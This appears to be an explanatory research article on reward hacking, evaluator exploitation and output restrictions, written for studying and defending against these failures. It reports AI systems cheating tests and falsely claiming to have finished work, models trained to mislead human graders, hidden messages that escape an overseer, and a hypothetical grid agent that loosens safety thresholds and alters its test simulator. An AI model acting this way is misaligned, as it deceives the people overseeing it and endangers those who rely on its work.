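# Free-form text and code outputs as a space for exploiting evaluators, and output restrictions as a defense

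## How AI outputs are scored, and what free-form output means

Free-form output is text, code or a plan whose wording, length and structure an AI system chooses. Examples include a chatbot's answer to a medical question and a coding assistant's patch for a broken program. Developers improve such systems by scoring their outputs and favouring those that score well. This works as long as the score tracks quality, but the number of possible free-form outputs is practically unlimited, and some score well without being good. For example, a wrong answer may be persuasive, or a program may pass its tests without doing its job. One family of defenses, called output restrictions, limits what a system may output or rewrites its output before anyone scores or uses it.

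### The scoring loop

Most modern AI training runs on a simple loop. A request comes in, the system produces one or more candidate outputs, an evaluator gives each candidate a score, and the developers use the scores to select an output or to train the system further. The evaluator is whoever or whatever does the scoring, and there are three main kinds:

- A person reads the output and rates it, or reads two outputs and picks the better one.
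- A learned model does the same job faster. It may be a reward model, which developers train on many human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer, or an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, often against a written list of criteria.
- A test program runs the code that the system wrote, or compares its final answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the selection step with five requests and four candidate outputs for each. The candidates for the first request score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is selected. In that example, the selected outputs are used for further training, a method called rejection sampling. Best-of-n generates and scores candidates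 in the same way but does not change the model. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques that put extra computation into a single answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The system writes outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This repeats with the adjusted model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. In that last step, the reward model scores the outputs in place of the people who made the comparisons, and no person reads them.

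Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both exert optimization pressure, meaning that they favour high-scoring outputs. The pressure can be weak or strong, and best-of-1,000 exerts more of it than best-of-4. Researchers often quantify it with KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from the original system's.

### True reward and proxy reward

An output's true reward is how good it is by the standard the designers care about. The evaluator's score only approximates this, so it is a proxy reward. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

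Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this in symbols. For a request x and an output y, let r\*(x, y) be the true reward and r̃(x, y) the proxy. The gap between them is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

A gap between the proxy and the true reward does harm when the two rank outputs differently. If an evaluator gave every output one extra point, best-of-n would still pick the same winner. Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward by this difference in ranking, and they trace it to compression. An evaluator reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Their example is a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator rates alike. Test programs have this weakness too. They check the final answer strictly, but most of them don't check how the system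 reached it.

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Over-optimization is the stage of training or selection when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

Nobody can measure the true reward directly on most free-form tasks, so researchers who want to catch reward hacking need a stand-in for it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single judge model scores responses during training, criterion by criterion. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then grades the same responses on the same criteria, and the reference score uses their unanimous verdicts. Only the judging models differ, so any difference between the two scores must come from them. The panel's agreement with human graders in medicine and science was between 79.4 and 81.3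 on macro-F1 (out of 100), which is roughly how well human graders agree with one another. The researchers therefore treat the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth. This seems right, because the comparison would not reveal a bad criterion or a mistake that the training judge and the whole panel share.

### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent whose behaviour is based entirely on scoring by approval. In his proposal, hosted on the alignment wiki Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, an agent named Arthur has a human overseer named Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

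Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks the action that best serves a goal. A goal-directed chess program makes the moves that win, whereas Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, so he plays no better than Hugh can judge. Hugh's judgement can still be very good, because Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, and the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, a team of assistants and powerful computers.

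This approach is attractive because of its safety. A designer who gives a machine a slightly wrong goal may also give it a reason to hide the mistake. By contrast, Christiano argues that if Hugh is careless or apathetic, Arthur will behave lackadaisically and Hugh will soon notice. Hugh can also approve of corrections to Arthur's design, so early mistakes are less likely to become permanent.

All of this depends on Hugh being able to judge every action that Arthur might consider. Arthur takes the action with the highest rating, so an error in Hugh's ratings is harmless as long as the overrated action stays below the top. But if one error lifts a bad action above all the good ones, Arthur takes the bad action, even if Hugh is right on average. The more actions Arthur can consider, the more chances there are for such an error. Best-of-n with a human evaluator is a small version of the same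 arrangement, with real ratings instead of predicted ones.

Christiano recognized that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. He proposed making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own ratings, so Arthur would not carry one out. This helps only if Hugh can judge the internal steps. Christiano wrote that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

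### The informed oversight problem

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why an overseer can fail to score an agent's output accurately even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. A strong overseer B scores the output y of a weaker agent A, and B wants the score B(y) to match the output's real value U(y). This works if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make with everything A knows. But B sees only y, and A may have had thoughts while choosing it that B never had.

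An agent might solve a large Sudoku that has many solutions and hand over part of the grid. The overseer wants to reward the fragment only if it belongs to a complete solution. The overseer is the better player and can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match the fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment belongs to one.

Arbital's other example is a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message. An overseer who can't detect the message has to give pictures with and without one the same score, so the agent has no incentive to leave messages out.

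The Sudoku case is easy to fix because the overseer can demand the full grid and the agent can show it. The cat picture has no such fix. A comment on the Arbital page points out that finding a message proves the picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. Arbital also considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with its output. This would let the overseer know what the agent knows, but only if the overseer understands how the agent thinks, which the page treats as a serious limitation.

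The post *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* observes that an agent often has many strategies that its overseer rates as good, some of which may be bad, and it may pick any of them. The post suggests rewarding the agent for spreading its choices over all the good-looking strategies, so that it can't settle on a bad one. A commenter replied that this works only if bad strategies are rare among the good-looking ones. The commenter thought they may well be common, because a good plan can be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary a lot in its other steps.

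For example, suppose a sound plan has ten steps and each step must take one exact form, so there is only one sound plan. Suppose also that a hidden mistake in any one step lets each of the other nine take three different forms. Then there are 10 × 3^9, or about 197,000, flawed plans that look fine to the overseer. An agent that chose at random, with equal probability, from the plans that look good would almost never choose the sound one.

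Training on approval makes errors harder to catch, because it removes the ones reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* about AI systems that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. They accept that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch, but such errors are not rare. They cite developers' figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are the extreme case, since honest work can't succeed there.

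### How large the output space is

A system's output space is the set of all outputs it may produce for a given request. Its size depends heavily on the form of the answer. For example, a warehouse might ask an AI system what to do about its falling stock of a spare part.

| Form of the answer | What the system may write | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether to reorder | 2 |
| One of ten options | One of ten order sizes | 10 |
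| A short form | A quantity from 0 to 999, one of 20 suppliers, one of 30 delivery days | 600,000 |
| A 100-token answer | A recommendation with reasons | 10^500 |
| A program of 1,000 tokens | Code that places future orders | 10^5,000 |

Language models write in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices at each of 100 positions, which gives (10^5)^100 = 10^500 strings. The program also differs from the other answers because, after the evaluator scores it once, it will run on stock levels that the evaluator never saw.

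Most of those 10^500 strings are nonsense, so the count is only an upper limit on the useful space. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer a way to estimate how much of the space a model tends to use. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, averaged over the output. On a story-writing task, it was 4.05 for one model before post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) and 2.17 after. Over 100 tokens, that gives roughly 10^61 texts before and 10^34 after. For a Llama model answering science and maths questions under tighter sampling settings, the factor was 1.28, or about fifty billion texts of 100 tokens. These figures are rough because the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer and the sampling left out the least likely tokens.

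Even the smallest of these numbers is far more than any evaluator could check one by one. They count the texts a model is likely to write, whether or not those texts are good. A low branching factor describes only what a model tends to write, and reinforcement learning changes that. Wang and colleagues warn that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. An output restriction, by contrast, rules outputs out however high they would have scored.

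### Four exploits and four restrictions

Free-form output allows four kinds of exploit. A system can word and argue a wrong answer in a way that persuades a human evaluator. A text can contain features or strings that trigger errors in a reward model or an LLM judge. Code or a plan can pass the evaluator's check without doing the task. An ordinary-looking text can also carry hidden information, for example in the choice between two synonyms.

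Developers can defend against such exploits with four main output restrictions. In paraphrasing, a second model rewords the output while keeping its meaning, which is meant to destroy anything that depended on the exact wording. A length limit caps the number of tokens the system may use. A fixed format makes the system fill in the fields of a schema, a formal description of what each field may contain, and software can enforce it by blocking every token that would break the rules. With a short list of permitted answers, the system can only choose from the list, so the warehouse gets one of its ten order sizes without an argument for it.

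## Why a larger space of outputs lets optimization find more evaluator errors

Every score is the sum of an output's true reward and an error:

r̃(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + e(x, y).

The error e is −Δ, where Δ is the gap from the previous section, so e is positive when the evaluator overrates an output. An output can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and both are usually true of the top-scoring output.

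Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of true reward and an independent error, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 outputs then scores about 2.5 above average, and the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 above average. Half of each margin is error, so the evaluator overrates the top-scoring output more as the number of candidates grows. A larger output space matters for the same reason, because its largest error tends to be larger. The largest of ten independent errors averages 1.5, and the largest of a million averages 4.9.

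In this example, the true reward rises along with the error, so the best of 1,000 outputs really is better than the best of 16. True reward falls only when the outputs with the largest errors are worse than the ones they replace.

### A three-output example

The economist Joshua Gans gives a small example of this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). In his example, a system answers a request in one of three ways. The evaluator's score is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature, which is something the evaluator rewards even though it is unrelated to quality.

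| Output | Base probability | True reward | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This evaluator would look good in testing. Its score correlates at 0.88 with the true reward on the outputs that the system normally writes. But C has the highest score and the lowest true reward, and it goes almost unnoticed because the system writes it only 2% of the time.

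Gans applies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the system moves away from its starting behaviour. The optimal system under this penalty multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. As λ shrinks toward zero, the probability of C approaches 1 and the average true reward drops from 0.743 to 0.4.

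Best-of-n on the same numbers gives the following:

| Candidates (n) | Chance that C wins | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the true reward peaks at four candidates. Extra candidates mostly replace B with A at first, then mostly replace A with C. If an output restriction ruled out C, developers could optimize as hard as they liked and still end up with A. But a restriction that ruled out A and kept C would do harm.

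### How much error optimization can add

KL divergence makes it possible to say how much damage a given amount of optimization can do. If the starting system writes output y with probability Q(y) and the optimized system writes it with probability P(y), then

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs and the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

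The formula follows from ranking all outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that the starting system is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density over the best-of-n outputs gives the formula. The result is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so sampling about 60 times as many candidates only roughly triples the KL divergence.

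The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. Ties are common when the output space is small, and the divergence is then lower than the formula predicts. In Gans's example, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.02) = 3.91, however many candidates the developers draw. Any finite list of answers that the starting system can give has a similar ceiling.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a bound on how much reward a system can gain at a given KL divergence. Their argument works equally well for error. Measure the error from its average under the starting system, and suppose that it has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ there. This means that for every t > 0,

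average of exp(t·e) under Q ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

A standard inequality from information theory holds for any quantity f:

average of f under P ≤ KL + log(average of exp(f) under Q).

Put f = t·e and divide by t. The average error under the optimized system is then at most KL/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, so one may choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is t = √(2·KL)/σ. The result is

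expected error gained ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The error gained is at most 1.92σ for best-of-16 and 3.44σ for best-of-1,000. These limits are close to the worst case. If errors were normally distributed and the score consisted only of error, best-of-16 would gain 1.77σ of error and best-of-1,000 would gain 3.24σ.

The bound doesn't require error and true reward to be independent. It also means that any rise in the average score beyond σ√(2·KL) must come from higher true reward. If best-of-16 raised the average score by 3σ, for instance, true reward would have risen by at least 1.08σ on average. But developers rarely know σ, since it depends on the true reward.

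The assumption about tails also limits how much the evaluator can overrate a rare output. The limit is 5.3σ for an output that the starting system writes one time in a million, and 7.4σ for one it writes one time in a trillion. The possible error therefore grows only slowly as outputs become rarer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when errors grow faster than this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the starting system, some other system can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting system is arbitrarily close to zero.

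A system can raise its average error with little KL divergence from its base distribution by producing enormous errors very rarely. Suppose that the error exceeds t in one output out of t². Outputs with an error above 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a million. Their errors average 2,000, so raising that probability to one in a hundred adds about 20 to the system's average error, at a KL divergence of about 0.08, which is less than that of best-of-2. Outputs with an error above a million have a base probability of one in a trillion. Their errors average two million, so raising that probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but at a divergence of only 0.00015. This doesn't work with Gaussian-like tails, because larger errors become rare so quickly that using them to add the same amount to the average increases the divergence.

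The resulting system behaves like the original almost all the time, so its average true reward barely changes while its average score is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A KL penalty doesn't prevent it. But they also prove that if true reward and error are both light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets true reward grow without limit. They concede that real errors don't seem to be independent of true reward.

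Although such systems exist, training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely raise the score and the divergence together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the easiest way to raise an already high score is then to make rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary outputs get worse.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, though the evidence was ambiguous for the larger model's scores on random tokens. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The sequences they found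 were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both are small and several years old, and a more thorough search might find sequences that raise the score more for the same divergence.

A small output space protects against heavy-tailed errors. Any finite set of outputs has a largest error, so its tail is never strictly heavy. For long texts, Kwa and colleagues count errors as heavy-tailed in effect if they follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values. A set of ten outputs is too small to show such a pattern. A bounded score, such as pass or fail, also rules out strict catastrophic Goodhart, but the error can still be huge if a passing output does enormous damage, because its true reward is then extremely low.

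### Over-optimization curves

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true reward that they could measure, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train proxy reward models. The researchers then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted these curves to the change in gold reward:

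- best-of-n: d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the rate at which errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). While the β term is small, the gain is roughly proportional to √KL, the same rate as in the bound above.

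The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization. The reinforcement learning curve fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows either formula.

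Gold reward models and GPT-4 can be wrong, so tasks with checkable answers give more reliable evidence. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer benchmark questions up to 512 times each and used a reward model to choose one answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model was poor at scoring answers to those tasks, and more candidates gave it more chances to choose a bad one.

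Their remedy supports the idea that the harmful errors lie in unusual outputs. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When this network predicts an answer's features poorly, the answer is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1% on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard it was 11.0%, compared with 22.1% from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. In one case, the penalty moved a wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first out of 1,000 down to 996th.

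### How far to optimize on a given amount of data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of comparison data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The K part is the bound derived above, except that σ is now the standard deviation of the true reward instead of the error. The log M part comes from counting the outputs that appear in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and in the model used for the proof, the data carry no information about any others. A system can therefore do no better than choose the best compared output that suits the request. If a fraction p of all outputs suits a given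 request, then on average at most 2pM of the compared outputs do, and the best of them is better than average by at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues consider it plausible that in practice the possible outputs far outnumber the comparisons, and for free text they certainly do. If only ten answers were permitted, 45 comparisons would cover every pair.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 requests. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a formula based on M itself.

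That figure makes the evidence for the exact form look stronger than it is. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the fit of √(log M) fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better. The larger proxies favoured √(log M) more clearly. They used no human labels, and they approximated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled responses instead of training a model.

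Under either formula, the returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, and doubling the 300,000 comparisons would add less than 3%.

The theory suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM). Stopping earlier misses some improvement, and going further risks over-optimization. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The experiments tested how the height of the peak depends on the data, so they don't confirm this rule. Because nobody has measured p for real requests, the rule is more useful for adjusting K as the dataset grows than for choosing its initial value.

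### When the objective is about outcomes

The worst result described so far is a system that does poorly on its task. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when optimizing a flawed objective ends in disaster. They consider objectives that score outcomes in the world, regardless of the actions that led to them. In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and scores well if outages are few and the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

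They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two levels. The higher level is the best that a system can do while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower level is what an extremely capable system achieves by pursuing an objective unrelated to those wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Their main theorem rests on these conditions:

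- The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another.
- How good an outcome is has no connection with whether the agent can bring it about.

Under these conditions, a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least

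D(v‖w)/p

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the threshold and w is slightly above the lower level, with true rewards scaled so that the best possible outcome is 1. D(v‖w) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over environments and taken for the easiest outcome.

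The requirement is so large because of the division by p. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so naming one safe outcome isn't enough. If each outcome is possible in only one environment out of a million, the proxy must rank a safe outcome at the top for about a million situations. With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits and the total is 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would supply at most about 13% of the total.

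Independence between outcomes is the condition most open to challenge, because people's preferences follow patterns. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same true reward, and the same formula holds with p as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p may stay very small, but this depends on how broad the groups are. A group as broad as "the lights stay on" would be easy to reach in most environments. The human writing that a model learns from before it sees any comparisons also contains much information about what people want, and this counts toward the total.

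Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability can preserve value. They penalize the agent's KL divergence from the best uninformed behaviour. If some of these uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy and level of optimization pressure make the agent do better than the uninformed starting point. This resembles the rising part of an over-optimization curve. The theorem doesn't show how to find the proxy or the right pressure, and the improvement may be tiny.

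These results don't transfer directly to approval, because the theorem covers only rewards that depend on outcomes, and in Christiano's proposal Hugh rates Arthur's action itself. One can try to apply the theorem anyway by treating Arthur's text as the outcome. For a single request, Arthur can produce any text, so p is 1 and the requirement shrinks from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. If Hugh's ratings must work for many requests and each text suits only a few of them, p becomes small again and the requirement grows. But the claim of catastrophe still doesn't follow, because a text optimized for a random score is usually nonsense, and it harms nobody unless someone acts on it.

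Plans and code are closer to the theorem because people do act on them. If the grid's operators had to approve each change before it ran, they could reject the looser thresholds, and Arthur would gain nothing from a plan to alter the simulator unless they rated that plan highly. This protects the operators only as far as they can foresee what a change will do, and a change with a well-hidden flaw could still get the top rating. Approval also loses this advantage if the operators rate each change after seeing the outage count and test results, because the agent then has a reason to influence those results, as it would if its objective were about outcomes.

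## Text that persuades human evaluators when it is wrong

Someone with three minutes to grade an answer about a 5,000-token story can't read the whole story, so they look for signs that usually accompany a right answer, such as fluent prose, a confident tone, quotations, figures and a consistent argument. A system can produce all of these for a wrong answer too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

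Training on approval strengthens these signs because they often pay better than being right. Suppose that a fraction p of a system's answers are right, and that the evaluator finds the error in a wrong answer with probability c. When the evaluator finds no error, the chance of approval is a, which depends on the signs. The approval rate is then

a × (1 − (1 − p) × c),

and the evaluator accepts a fraction a × (1 − c) of the wrong answers. With p = 0.5, c = 0.3 and a = 0.6, the approval rate is 51%. Raising p by ten percentage points adds 1.8 points to it, and raising a by ten points adds 8.5. Accuracy pays better than the signs only if the evaluator catches more than about 91% of errors, and if c is zero, accuracy earns nothing at all. This simple model leaves out how hard each improvement is, so a system that can easily become more accurate may still do so.

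### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran a widely cited test of this in 2024, using models of about 7 billion parameters that are much weaker than current systems. In the question-answering task, a Llama 2 model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could compare evaluators' approval with correctness.

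The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs. For programs, the proxy reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, and this proxy correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

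Human evaluators made the final judgments and earned more money for correct ones. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
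|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the rise of about 24 points on questions and 18 on programs. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were not putting in less effort, since they used their full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

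The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence sounded authoritative and the arguments were consistent. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

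Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector that uses a model's internal activations. A similar detector had scored 99.3, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed all the tests. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the proxy rewards. Because this training didn't reward good arguments, the arguments for answers were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". On programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to correctness. These results support the claim that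 the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the training setup

The question-answering result depends on an unusual setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models scored the arguments without access to the story. In the formula above, c was close to zero and the system had little chance to raise p, so it could improve almost nothing except persuasion.

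Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model: the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both the system and the reward model the full story, and had the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the model or the instructions must also have contributed to the original pattern.

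Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real graders can't check long sources either. This is a fair point about graders in general, but the human evaluators in their experiment had the passage for three minutes, while the reward models were never given it. The original experiment is better evidence about training with an evaluator that can't check facts than about ordinary RLHF. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

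The rerun included no human evaluators and used a model from 2024, so it doesn't settle how often current systems mislead paid graders. The researchers don't dispute that approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed products, where developers optimized for feedback from users instead of paid annotators. Users can reward flattery as well as false arguments. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that human evaluators tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. It also says OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

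### Persuading the public

Current AI systems are very good at persuasion when asked to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

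| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement over control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

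The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Because they changed length and speed together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

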